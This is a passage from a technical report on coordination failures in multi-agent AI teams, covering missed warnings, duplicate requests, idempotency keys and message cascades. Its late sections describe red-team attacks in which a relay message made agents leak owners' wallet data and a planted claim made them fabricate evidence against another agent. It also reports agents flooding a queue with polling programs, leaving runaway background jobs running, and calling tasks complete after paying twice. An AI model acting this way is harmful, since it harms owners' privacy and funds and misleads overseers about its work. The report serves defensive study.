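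In one set of tasks, where the agent could find a safe course of action by itself, four-agent teams broke a rule in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with the neutral one and 1.0% with none. The real messages often recommended acting at once. In another set, where the agent needed information that only a colleague had, the real message raised safe completions by 74.2 percentage points over no message. Testing a planted warning in the same way, with a real message, a neutral one and none, would separate the effect of its content from the effect of one more item in the inbox.

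No published study appears to have planted urgent requests among language-model agents and increased the message traffic step by step. The inbox experiments by Sreedhar and colleagues come closest, but they do not show at what volume problems start. The test with 32 waiting messages varied how many the agent could read instead of the amount of traffic, and the test with extra messages in the context gives results at only two volumes.

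A well-known parallel for single models is the needle-in-a-haystack test, which *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reviews. Researchers hide a fact in long, unrelated text and ask the model a question that requires it. This is easier than the lead's job because the question specifies what to look for, whereas nobody tells the lead that a warning exists. The filler in the original versions also looked nothing like the hidden fact, while a warning about a script sits among hundreds of reports about scripts.

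### How many planted requests are enough

Suppose a team misses 6 of 40 planted requests, or 15%. The true rate could be quite different. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of requests and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 40, it runs from about 7% to 29%. The table applies it to invented results from the migration test.

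| Routine updates | Missed, out of 40 | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.4% to 13% |
| 100 | 2 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| 200 | 6 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| 400 | 18 | 45% | 31% to 60% |

These results would show that 400 updates cause serious trouble, but not that 200 are worse than 100. An operator needs about 140 requests at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 5% and 15%.

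A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. If the true miss rate were 1%, a team would still have a 5% chance of getting through 300 requests without a miss, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. No misses in 300 therefore rules out only rates much above 1%, and a team that receives 1,000 important requests a year could still miss ten. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the miss rate after *n* requests without a miss is about 3/*n*.

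All these figures assume that the requests are independent, but an overloaded lead may miss all ten warnings in a run together. If *n* requests are divided into runs of *k* requests each, and outcomes within a run have a correlation of *r*, the effective number of requests is roughly *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). For 40 requests in four runs of ten, with a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is about 14. Replaying one warning 40 times also gives an operator less information than testing 40 different warnings in 40 runs. Zhu repeated each combination of task and model five times but based the uncertainty on the number of tasks, without counting repeats as separate tasks.

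### Injecting faults on purpose

Planting requests is a form of fault injection, in which engineers cause a problem deliberately instead of waiting for it. Zhou and colleagues used the same approach for damaged and missing messages. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, covered a wider range, with 15 kinds of fault. They altered prompts, rewrote agents' outputs, or changed where messages went. Three of the faults produce message noise:

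- A **message storm** delivers many copies of one message to its receiver.
- A **message cycle** sends messages back to the agent that wrote them.
- **Broadcast amplification** sends a message meant for one agent to others that have no use for it.

The main score is the share of tasks a team still solves with the fault, out of those it solved without it. Three other rates show where recovery fails: how often the team reacted to the fault, how often a reaction fixed it, and how often a team that reacted finished the task. The last two differ when an agent repairs the immediate error but the damage has already spread.

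Jia and colleagues tested three systems with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They could inject the three communication faults only into MetaGPT, because the other two systems had no separate messaging component. MetaGPT kept more than 93% of its successes under all three faults, but only 44% to 56% with an unworkable plan. Jia and colleagues call communication faults the least destructive kind.

That conclusion is too broad for other teams. MetaGPT's software removes duplicates, detects cycles and passes each agent only messages from relevant colleagues, so the filter caught every injected fault before an agent had to deal with it. The experiment shows that fixed rules work well against exact copies and misdirected messages. It does not show how agents cope when noise reaches them, or whether the filter would catch a reworded request. The tasks were also short programming exercises that contained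 no warnings for agents to miss. An operator could adapt the method by rewording the copies, running the team with and without its filter, and planting a request among the injected messages.

### Recognised tests and empty acknowledgements

An agent that recognises a planted message might take extra care, which makes the miss rate look too low, or dismiss the message as a drill, which makes the rate look too high. Planted messages should therefore copy the style of real ones, come from the helper that would normally send them and use the normal channel. To check whether they are recognisable, the operator can ask a separate model to pick them out from a mix of planted and real messages. If it does better than chance, the agents may be able to as well. The operator should also search the agents' reasoning for mentions of a test, and report the miss rate with and without the runs in which they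 appear.

Running the test on a copy of the system is safer. A false stop order in a live team halts real work, and agents that keep a memory between tasks may treat later stop orders as drills.

The other common mistake is to count a reply as a success. In the migration example, a test that counted replies would have recorded a quick acknowledgement and no miss. The operator should record replies and actions separately. If a team acknowledges 38 of 40 warnings but acts on only 30, it acknowledged at least eight without acting on them, and faster delivery would not have helped with those.

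## Removing duplicate requests

Duplicate requests take up room in the receiver's inbox and context, and a receiver that acts on every copy may pay a bill or email a customer twice. Engineers of distributed systems, in which separate computers cooperate by exchanging messages, have long handled the problem of repeated actions by labelling each request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat. This works for agents too, as long as software resends the request unchanged. It fails when an agent rewords a request or when two agents ask for the same thing. The usual fallback is to merge messages that look alike, but this can delete a warning.

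### Why senders repeat themselves

Suppose a helper in the migration has to pay a hosting company €900 for extra storage. It sends a request to a payment service and gets no reply for five seconds. The network may have lost the request, the service may still be working on it, or the service may have paid and the network may have lost the reply. The helper can't tell which, so it risks leaving the company unpaid if it gives up and paying twice, €1,800 in total, if it sends the request again.

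A more reliable network would not solve this. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) points out that a network can discard the copies it makes itself, but when a program gives up waiting and asks again, the network treats the second request as a new message. Only the programs at the two ends can tell that the requests are the same. In one of the paper's examples, a person gets no response from a remote computer and starts a second login. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the software retries that reached agents as second copies were repeats of the same kind.

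A delivery receipt does not help much either. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but Saltzer and colleagues report that this was of little use to applications, because a sender wants to know whether the receiver acted. Only the receiving program can report whether it did. In the migration, a helper should therefore keep its warning open after a "delivered" receipt until the lead confirms that the script is on hold.

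### Delivery guarantees

With at-most-once handling, the sender sends a request only once, so the action happens once or not at all. With at-least-once handling, the sender repeats the request until it gets a confirmation, so the action happens once or several times. Effectively-once handling combines repeated sending with a receiver that recognises repeats, so the action happens once even if the request arrives several times. *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes the first two as relatively simple and the third as more difficult.

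The "exactly once" delivery that some message-queue software offers can be limited in scope. According to *Handling duplicate messages using the Idempotent consumer pattern* (2020), the guarantee in Apache Kafka, a widely used queue, covers only Kafka's own messaging. A program that reads from the queue can still pay the same bill twice through an outside service.

The right choice depends on what a repeated request would do. An operation is idempotent if carrying it out several times has the same effect as carrying it out once. "Hold script 14" is idempotent, but "Delay script 14 by an hour" is not, because three copies delay it by three hours. A helper can ask for the same delay safely by writing "run script 14 no earlier than 15:00".

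AWS uses at-least-once handling by default for the steps of long-running programs, and recommends at-most-once handling for actions such as charging a card or sending a text message. At-least-once handling suits warnings because the lead uses only a few extra tokens if it reads one twice, but the company loses its customer records if the lead misses it.

### How an idempotency key works

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to a request so that the receiver can recognise a repeat and not act twice. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common format for web services. Their text is a working draft and not a standard, but it lists 19 companies and projects that already use such keys or something similar, including Stripe and PayPal. The full procedure has seven steps:

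1. **Create the key.** Before the first attempt, the sender's software generates a random key, saves it with the task and puts it on every attempt.
2. **Look it up.** The service checks whether it has a record of the key.
3. **Lock.** If there is no record, the service creates one that says "in progress". It has to check and write in a single step, because otherwise two copies that arrive together could both find no record.
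4. **Act.** The service makes the payment.
5. **Store the result.** The service saves the receipt with the key and replies.
6. **Return the result on repeats.** If the same key arrives again, the service sends back the saved receipt and does nothing else.
7. **Expire.** The service deletes the record after a period that it has told its users about.

Suppose the bank takes eight seconds to make the €900 payment and the network then loses the service's first reply. The helper's software sends the request three times.

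| Time | What the service finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | No record of the key | Locks the key and starts the payment |
| 10:00:05 | A record that says "in progress" | Replies that the request is still running (error 409) |
| 10:00:30 | A stored receipt | Returns the receipt |

The company gets €900 once. Jena and Dalal add a fingerprint, a short code the service computes from the request's content. If a bug put the same key on a request for €9,000, the fingerprints would differ and the service would reject the new request (error 422) instead of returning the old receipt.

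The sender should also increase the wait before each retry by a partly random amount. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that many clients retrying at the same moment can overwhelm a server that is already in trouble.

### When the service crashes halfway

The weak point is between steps 4 and 5. If the service pays the bank and crashes before it stores the receipt, the record is still marked "in progress" when the service restarts. If the lock never expired, the helper would keep getting the same error and nobody would learn whether the company got its money, but an expiring lock would let the next retry pay again. Reversing the two steps does not help, because a crash between them would leave a receipt for a payment that never happened.

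If the action changes the service's own database, the service can save the change and the result in one transaction, so that the database keeps either both or neither. A bank payment happens outside that database, so the service has to pass the key on to the bank for the bank to recognise the repeat as well.

A lead agent may read the same request twice, reworded the second time, and call the payment service for each. If the software generates a new key for every call, the service receives two valid requests with different keys and pays both. The software should therefore derive the payment key from the original request's key, and the agent that rewords the request has to keep that key too. This follows from the argument by Saltzer and colleagues, because the service that moves the money has to detect the repeat.

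### Why checking first is not enough

A capable agent can avoid many duplicates without a key by checking whether its first request took effect before sending another. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works in 25,930 runs, using nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. Li's software introduced faults and kept its own record of every action that took effect, so the score did not depend on the agents' reports.

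The strongest models, when told to do everything exactly once, produced a duplicate in 0.5% of runs where a service had acted but its reply was missing. Weaker models did so in 18%. The strongest models produced duplicates in 56% of runs when the first request was still in progress as they checked, and in 74% when the network delivered a request twice, which an agent can't undo by checking afterwards.

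Li also proved that no amount of care can solve the case of the late request. Suppose that a request times out but takes effect after a further delay *δ*, and that the effect takes up to *λ* to become visible. Suppose also that an agent relies only on checking, and always finishes the job within a time *T* when the request really is lost. The agent must then produce a duplicate whenever

*δ* > *T* + *λ*.

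An agent cannot tell a lost request from a late one until the late one appears, so if it resends in the first case, it will also resend in the second. For example, an agent might send a payment, wait one minute, find no payment and pay again. If the first payment then goes through after 90 seconds, the agent has paid twice. Waiting longer prevents this only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few do.

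Keys remove the dilemma because a late original and its repeat carry the same label. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In every run that still had duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it on the retry. When software attached the keys, 99% of runs finished the job with no duplicate. Automatic retries without keys lowered the share of runs that did so from 72% to 50%.

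In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete. An operator who wants to know whether a team pays bills twice therefore has to check the bank's records.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, show that the label on an invalid key can lead a model to use it. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna that a request had timed out and that repeating it with the original key was safe, but they also showed it a second, invalid key. When they called the invalid key an "alternative key string", Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 cases. When they called it a "candidate recovery key", Luna reused the original key in only 10 of 40 cases, retried with the invalid key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19.

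Two sibling models, Sol and Terra, were right every time. The models had to answer without any reasoning, and the misleading label was included to cause mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. But an agent team's logs contain many keys from other requests, and software that stores the key with the task does not have to choose among them.

### Repeats that a key does not connect

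Meiklejohn (2026) argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 8* that agent researchers are rediscovering problems that distributed-systems engineers solved decades ago, except that agents make errors of meaning. Duplicate requests are an example. A conventional program repeats a request character for character, but an agent that gets no answer to "Which database should I use?" may next write "Still blocked on the database choice". If the agent treats this as a new message, its software gives the message a new key.

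Separate agents can also make the same request without knowing of each other. In Anthropic's experiment, 18 agents that ran on the same model and started building a game at the same time chose the same branch name, "mvp-game-loop". According to Anthropic, agents differ only in their context, surrounding software and model, so agents that share all three tend to make the same choice even when they have many options. In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive and could talk to each other first, but over half chose one of two projects. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to make the same choice less often.

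But identical requests are not always duplicates. If the team needed only one basic version of the game, 17 of the 18 agents should have done something else. If each request was for a separate workspace, software that merged the requests would have put 18 agents' edits on one branch. Adding each agent's name to its branch name would prevent that clash, but it would hide the wasted work if the team needed only one version.

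The largest public record of agents repeating themselves comes from Moltbook, a social network where all the participants are AI agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 34.1% of posts and comments in the network's first three and a half days were exact duplicates. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) covered nine days and counted 51.2% of comments and about a fifth of posts as duplicates.

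These figures are a poor guide to working teams. A few texts produced much of the repetition, and one comment alone appeared 10,637 times. In the largest coordinated campaign, the same instruction for creating a cryptocurrency token appeared 2,411 times under 136 agent names, which suggests that one owner had many accounts. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Moltbook itself flagged 10.0% of 1.3 million posts as spam over 40 days. The agents also had no shared task, so a repeated comment wasted readers' attention but did not repeat any work.

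### Three ways to recognise a repeat

Software can recognise repeated requests by matching a random key, matching a key that describes the intended effect, or comparing what the messages mean. The table shows how each method would handle a request to hold script 14.

| Method | What the software compares | What it catches | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random key | A label such as "83f1" | Automatic resends | Misses rewordings and requests from other agents |
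| Key from the intended effect | "Migration 7, run 2, script 14, hold" | Rewordings and other agents' requests, if the fields match | Merges different requests if a field is missing |
| Matching by meaning | A similarity score between two texts | Repeats in free text | Merges different warnings that sound alike |

Random keys almost never merge two different requests, so they are the safe choice for every automatic resend. Keys based on a request's intended effect cover more cases but take more thought to design. They are usually hashes, which are short codes that software computes from text and that change if the text changes at all. The text used for the hash therefore determines which requests count as the same.

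*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a time window. Because the key includes the agent's identity, two agents asking for the same payment get two keys. A request also gets a new key if the agent rewords its description or retries it just after the window closes.

AWS recommends computing the key that identifies duplicate requests from the workflow, the type of task and the body of the request. Requests from two agents in the same workflow then match as long as their text is exactly the same. AWS's software tools also let developers leave out parts of the content that change on every attempt.

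Leaving too much out of a key is dangerous because the service may treat a new request as a duplicate. Suppose the key for stop orders contains only the script and the action. The lead holds script 14 on Monday, fixes it, and runs it again on Wednesday. A helper then finds a new fault and sends another stop order, but the service finds Monday's key and returns "already held" while the script runs. Adding the run number to the key solves this. Similarly, a payment key needs the invoice number because a customer may owe the same amount twice.

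The fields also have to be consistent. If one helper writes "script 14" and another writes the file's name, their keys differ. Having agents pick the action and the target from fixed lists is safer than having software extract them from prose. But such keys are easy to guess, and Jena and Dalal warn that an attacker who can guess a key may be able to fetch another client's stored result. They suggest that the service combine the key with client details that only the service knows. In an agent team, those details should identify the whole team, because details of a single agent would again give duplicate requests from different agents different keys.

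### How a loose threshold merges two warnings

Matching by meaning is tempting because it needs no fields. The software gives each pair of messages a similarity score and merges those above a threshold. A simple score is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of words that two messages share by the number of different words in both together:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

Consider three messages from helpers in the migration:

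- "Hold script 14: it deletes customer records that have no backup."
- "Hold script 15: it deletes customer records that have no backup."
- "Please stop step 14, nobody has copied the data it removes."

The first and third messages are duplicates but share only two words out of 20, for a similarity of 0.10. The first and second concern different scripts but share 10 words out of 12, for a similarity of 0.83. Any threshold low enough to merge the duplicates therefore also merges the two different warnings. A threshold of 0.8 merges the different warnings but not the duplicates. If the lead then sees only the first message, it holds script 14 and lets script 15 delete its records.

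Scores based on meaning handle synonyms better. But the warnings about scripts 14 and 15 also mean nearly the same thing, so a high score doesn't prove that one answer would settle both.

Small changes in the threshold can greatly change how many items count as near-duplicates. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) applied such a score to 2,724 tools from a benchmark, after removing exact copies. It classed 16.7% as near-duplicates at a threshold of 0.70, 6.2% at 0.85 and 2.7% at 0.90.

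The benefit of looser matching also varies. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that among 13,197 prompts people had typed to chatbots, exact matching found 5.81% duplicates and a word-based method with a threshold of 0.9 found 31.32%. *How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) reports that looser matching added only 1.5 percentage points in a collection of clinical text written by a language model. The model's repetition there was mostly word for word, so exact matching, which carries far less risk of merging different messages, removed nearly all of it.

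Holtz concludes that Moltbook's agents copied texts verbatim and rarely adapted them, because only 0.20% of sampled pairs of distinct messages had a similarity above 0.5. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because few random pairs match even when many messages have a near-copy. Among the roughly 85,000 distinct messages, a single template in 3,800 slightly different versions would be enough to produce a figure of 0.20%.

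Public consultations offer a larger test, since campaigns send governments the same letter thousands of times. *DOCKET* (2026) grouped 10.79 million comments on proposed US rules by shared wording. Only 424 groups had 1,000 or more comments, but they held 20.3% of the total. The method counted letters as different if a campaign's software had reordered the sentences or replaced words with synonyms. An agent makes the same kinds of changes when it rephrases a question.

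*When Models Disagree* (2026), which also sorted public comments, left texts shorter than 350 characters out of its duplicate removal because short texts produced false matches. The three warnings above are all far shorter. An operator can guard against false matches by letting software merge only exact copies and messages with matching effect keys. The software can then suggest which other messages belong together based on their meaning, and the inbox can show them side by side without deleting any.

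### Keep the second route, but act once

An operator who dislikes duplicates may want to remove the second route by which a message can travel, but experiments by Zhou and colleagues show that this can be harmful. They ran 100 tasks in online shopping, website administration, forum use, software repair and office work, using three models in three team structures. Their software intercepted messages at one of three points: the request to the agent that does the work (the Worker), the result its tools return, or the evidence the Worker passes on for a decision. In the main test the software introduced 15,882 faults, and 80.2% of the runs with these faults failed.

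| Structure | How the evidence reaches the decision | Tasks solved despite a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | From the Worker through a Verifier | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | From the Worker to a Supervisor, which decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | Through the Verifier, and directly from the Worker as well | 53.0% |

The gap depends heavily on where the faults occurred. Five of the six faults in the main test struck the handover of evidence, and the direct route carried a copy from before the fault. This second route raised success by about 66 percentage points when the evidence was lost at the handover, but changed it by less than one point when the fault came before the Worker had any evidence to send. The overall 53.0% therefore does not predict the result for another team, but the comparison shows that a second route can rescue a run if the fault does not affect that route. In a matched comparison,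 replacing the model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5% of failed runs, while changing to the flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0%.

Repeating a request can serve the same purpose as a second route. In the website tasks, the Worker looked things up repeatedly, so it could replace a lost result. In one set of 110 runs where a result was lost, the Worker received a later result in 82, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. A filter that blocked the later lookups as duplicates would have removed the Worker's only way to recover.

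A second copy of a message helps less when the first arrives damaged. In a matched comparison, the flat structure removed most of the visible failures but few of the silent ones, which usually begin when an agent accepts an incomplete or altered message. Silent failures made up 51.6% of the remaining failures, partly because the scoring was strict. In one example, the team gave the right answer but was marked as failing because its Verifier had accepted a message without three required pieces of evidence.

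Zhou and colleagues then tested two protections. The first resent lost messages and suppressed duplicates. When messages vanished or arrived twice, it raised success from 0% to 100%. The second checked whether the evidence was complete and fetched it again if not. When part of the evidence was missing, it raised success from 55.6% to 100%. Of 106 failures without protection, the first fixed 67.9% and the second fixed the other 32.1%. Forwarding another copy of corrupted evidence did not help because the copy contained the same error, so the source had to be checked again.

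The migration team should therefore send an important warning both to the lead's inbox and to the shared board, with the same key on both copies. The first copy to arrive puts the script on hold, and the second triggers no further action. The software should still compare the two, because a filter that keeps whichever copy arrives first may keep a shortened version and discard the full one. A payment system can sensibly refuse a request whose content does not match its key, but a mismatch in a warning is a reason to show the lead both versions and ask the helper what it meant.

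### Keep a count when merging

A merged entry should give the times of the first and latest messages, the number of messages, their senders, any details that differ, and whether anyone has acted. It should also keep the earliest message's place in the queue, so that repeating a warning never delays it. An entry might read, "Script 14 deletes records with no backup. Five messages from two helpers, 10:02 to 10:09. Not on hold." The lead reads one item instead of five and can see that the problem is still open. Process plants group related alarms for a similar reason.

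Repeated requests can signal urgency. A helper that asks a fourth time may be unable to continue its work, and one that repeats a warning after an acknowledgement may have noticed that the script is still scheduled. But an agent may also repeat itself because it is stuck in a loop. Sorting by message count alone would put the noisiest senders first, and on Moltbook it would have put the comment with 10,637 copies at the top.

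The number of separate senders is more informative, but two helpers that run on the same model and read the same log may make the same mistake. Their agreement is much stronger evidence if one read the script and the other checked the backups, so the entry should record how each helper found out.

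## Stopping loops and cascades of messages

A duplicate filter does not help when the messages are all different but unnecessary, as in a round of acknowledgements and thanks. Whether such an exchange dies out or keeps growing depends mostly on the reply factor *R*, the average number of further messages that one message causes.

### How the reply factor sets the total

The message that starts a cascade causes *R* replies on average. Each reply causes *R* more, so the second round has *R*² messages and the third *R*³. If *R* is below 1, the expected total *E*, including the starting message, is

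*E* = 1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *R*).

The last step works because multiplying the series by *R* gives the same series without its first term, so *RE* = *E* − 1. The expected total is 2 messages when *R* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. When *R* is 1 or more, the rounds stop shrinking and the expected total has no limit.

Suppose 20 agents share a channel, each answers any given message with a probability of 0.04, and every answer goes to the whole channel. Each message has 19 readers, so *R*, the expected number of answers per message, is 19 × 0.04 = 0.76, and the expected total is about 4.2 messages, including the first. In a team of 40 agents with the same reply probability, *R* is 39 × 0.04 = 1.56 and the cascade can continue indefinitely. The threshold is 26 agents, where *R* reaches 1. A quiet trial with 20 agents therefore gives an operator little assurance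 about a team twice that size.

Even in the larger team, some cascades fizzle out. A cascade dies out only if each of the 39 readers either stays silent or starts a branch that itself dies out, so the probability *q* of dying out satisfies

*q* = (0.96 + 0.04*q*)³⁹.

The solution below 1 is about 0.37, so about 37% of cascades die out on their own, and an operator who tries one broadcast has a better than one-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. The other 63% grow until something outside the formula stops them.

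### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that every message has the same *R*, that agents decide independently whether to reply, that there are always more agents to answer, and that *R* stays the same as traffic grows. Real teams break all four assumptions, sometimes in helpful ways.

The 40-agent example also depends on replies going to everyone. If replies go only to the sender, the broadcast still draws 1.56 replies on average, but each reply has only one reader, who answers it with probability 0.04. The expected total is then 1 + 1.56 / (1 − 0.04), or about 2.6 messages.

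Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, shows how much *R* can vary within one conversation. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analysed the comments from the network's first week. A post that received any comments drew 5.57 direct replies on average, a comment on a post drew 0.153, and a reply to a comment drew 0.008. The average thread stopped at 6.43 comments, although the reply rate for posts alone would have predicted an endless cascade. Holtz found the same pattern over a shorter period, with 7.7 direct replies per post and 0.07 per comment.

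These low figures for comments are mildly reassuring, but they may not carry over to a team at work. Eziz points out that the site's ranking of posts, its moderation or the agents' schedules could also explain them. The share of comments that received a reply also ranged from 0.9% in communities that Eziz classed as spam to 11% in casual ones, and was 1.7% in technical ones.

The sender may matter as well. *MoltGraph* (2026) reports that in one Moltbook community, 97% of comments by three particular agents were followed by other agents' comments on the same post. This is weaker evidence of a high *R* than it seems, because the first of these later comments came after 26 to 146 minutes on average, and busy threads attract comments anyway.

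When agents on Moltbook did reply to a comment, half of the replies in Eziz's data came within 4.55 seconds and 98% within five minutes. At the median pace, ten rounds of replies take about 45 seconds, by which time the 40-agent example has produced 236 messages on average. A person would still be reading the first few messages, so software has to stop the cascade.

Measuring *R* from a finished log has a trap. Suppose a log has *N* messages, *s* of which started a cascade, and every other message has exactly one cause. The log then contains *N* − *s* replies, so the average number of replies per message is

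(*N* − *s*) / *N*,

which is always below 1. For example, a cascade with rounds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 messages that ends when the budget runs out has 30 replies among 31 messages. The overall average is 0.97, although every round was twice the size of the one before. An operator should compute *R* separately for each round, using the recorded cause of each message, and leave out the last round before any cut-off.

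### A flood that no reply caused

Some message floods come from timers rather than replies. In one Anthropic experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly wrote background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Ten such programs would send 2.4 million requests in a little over two hours. The model writes the program once, and the program then repeats its request without further model calls, so a monitor that tracks token use could miss the flood. The flood would not show up in the reply factor either, because no message causes the next one.

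Each agent could justify its polling, since an agent that asked less often than the others would get fewer turns. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on a protocol, such as a fixed order of turns, but adds that its success depends on the agents' instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate. An operator could avoid relying on that willingness by having the queue give each job a ticket and notify the agent when its turn comes, so the agent has no reason to poll.

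### Relays and pile-ons in Microsoft's test

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The agents ran on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5-class variants, and a timer activated each agent every few minutes. They could post in a forum, send direct messages, trade goods and pay each other.

In one test, an attacker sent a message framed as a relay game to one agent in a group of six. The attacker told the agent to fetch its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, pick another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. All six agents complied. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for over 12 minutes, using more than 100 model calls, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take.

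Each agent forwarded the instructions to one other, so *R* was 1. The traffic never grew, so an alarm for sudden surges might not have gone off, yet the exchange would not have ended on its own. Limits did end it, but only after the relay had used up action budgets that the agents' owners were paying for. This may have kept the agents from finishing other work. An agent with no budget left might also be unable to send a warning.

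In another test, the attacker got an agent called Bob to post a false claim that an agent called Charlie was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to vote and comment. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and Bob wrote 108 of them. Other agents invented supporting evidence. One agent objected that the thread was a "vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes, so the voting system pushed down the message that readers most needed.

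The platform required a 30-minute wait between posts. At that pace, Bob would have needed more than two days to write 108 comments, so either the wait did not apply to comments or the pile-on lasted that long. Limiting one kind of message does little if agents can keep sending another kind.

Both cascades began with a deliberate attack, so they show that a network of agents can produce a cascade, but not how often this happens. But the relay needed no technical trick, so a careless instruction to "pass this on to whoever is affected" could start a similar one.

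### The loop in Agents of Chaos: one hour or nine days

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers probed agents that had email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. The agents in the looping tests, Ash and Flux, ran on the open model Kimi K2.5. A researcher who did not own them told each to respond with its thoughts and a follow-up question whenever the other posted. The two agents then designed a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for.

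Accounts of how long this lasted differ. The first version of *Agents of Chaos*, from 23 February 2026, reports that it lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and that the owner intervened. The current version reports that it lasted about an hour on 8 February, after which the agents shut down their own scheduled relay jobs. The change probably came from checking the paper against its logs, since the researchers list corrections found that way on a page called *Agents of Chaos — Suggestions*. The Decoder's article *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* still gives the nine-day figure.

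The corrected figure of one hour is the one to use, and it changes the lesson. In the first version, the agents could not stop without their owner, but they actually stopped by themselves after an hour of unnecessary work.

Three other attempts to cause a loop had mixed results. When the researcher asked Ash to watch its files until nothing changed, it checked for about three minutes and stopped. When the researcher asked it to monitor a file that every check would alter, Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the set-up was complete. It correctly predicted, when asked, that monitoring ten such files would waste resources, but it left both programs running. In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux and stayed confused for about six minutes. Ash identified the mistake and did not intervene.

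The researchers began these tests after a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other in what looked like an endless loop and took Flux down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. A log of what triggered each message would have shown this before the owner removed a working agent.

### When an overload keeps itself going

The reply factor can also rise because the team is already overloaded. Senders that get no answer resend their requests, the extra copies delay the answers further, and the delay causes more resending. Engineers call this a retry storm.

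Suppose the lead in a team can answer ten requests a minute and its helpers together send eight. A helper that gets no answer resends its request after one minute and again after two minutes. Normally the lead answers promptly and no helper resends. Then a slow command keeps the lead busy for five minutes. When the command finishes, 96 messages are waiting: 40 requests, 32 first resends and 24 second resends.

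The lead now needs almost ten minutes to reach a new request, so the helper that sent it resends it twice. Messages arrive at 24 a minute and the lead answers ten a minute, so the queue grows by 14 a minute, even though the slow command has finished and the helpers have no more questions than before.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021), which describes examples from years of operating large systems. A metastable failure is an overload that continues after its cause has gone. In an ordinary overload, the system recovers once the shock passes (Haeberlen, *Modeling Metastability*, 2025). For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports and attributed at least four of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to metastable failures.

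Reading notes on the original paper, *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, describe three states: stable, vulnerable and metastable. Rising load makes a stable system vulnerable, and a trigger can then push it into the metastable state. A vulnerable system is still healthy and can run for a long time, as the lead in the example does at 80% of its capacity. Leaving the metastable state requires strong intervention, such as a restart or a drastic cut in load. Bronson and colleagues observe that these failures are much easier to explain afterwards than to predict.

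In the example, the operator has to stop the resending. The 96 waiting messages then clear in 48 minutes, because the lead answers two more messages a minute than arrive. Software that recognises copies by their idempotency keys could cut the backlog from 96 to 40 before the lead reads any.

The evidence for metastable failure comes from data centres. An agent team has the same conditions, but Anthropic's job queue is not an example, because the shortage that set off the flood never went away. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing formulas, simulations and imitation services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. Operators can run a simpler check on agents by pausing the lead of a test team for one, five and ten minutes and seeing whether its queue shrinks afterwards.

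### Hop limits

A hop limit stops a chain after a set number of steps. The starting message carries the number 0, and the software adds one to each reply or forwarded copy. Once a message has reached the limit, the software does not deliver any reply to it. With a limit of *h* hops, the expected total is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ʰ.

For the 40-agent team and three hops, this is 1 + 1.56 + 2.43 + 3.80, or about 8.8 messages.

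| Hop limit | 20 agents (*R* = 0.76) | 40 agents (*R* = 1.56) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 24 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 236 |
| None | 4.2 | No limit |

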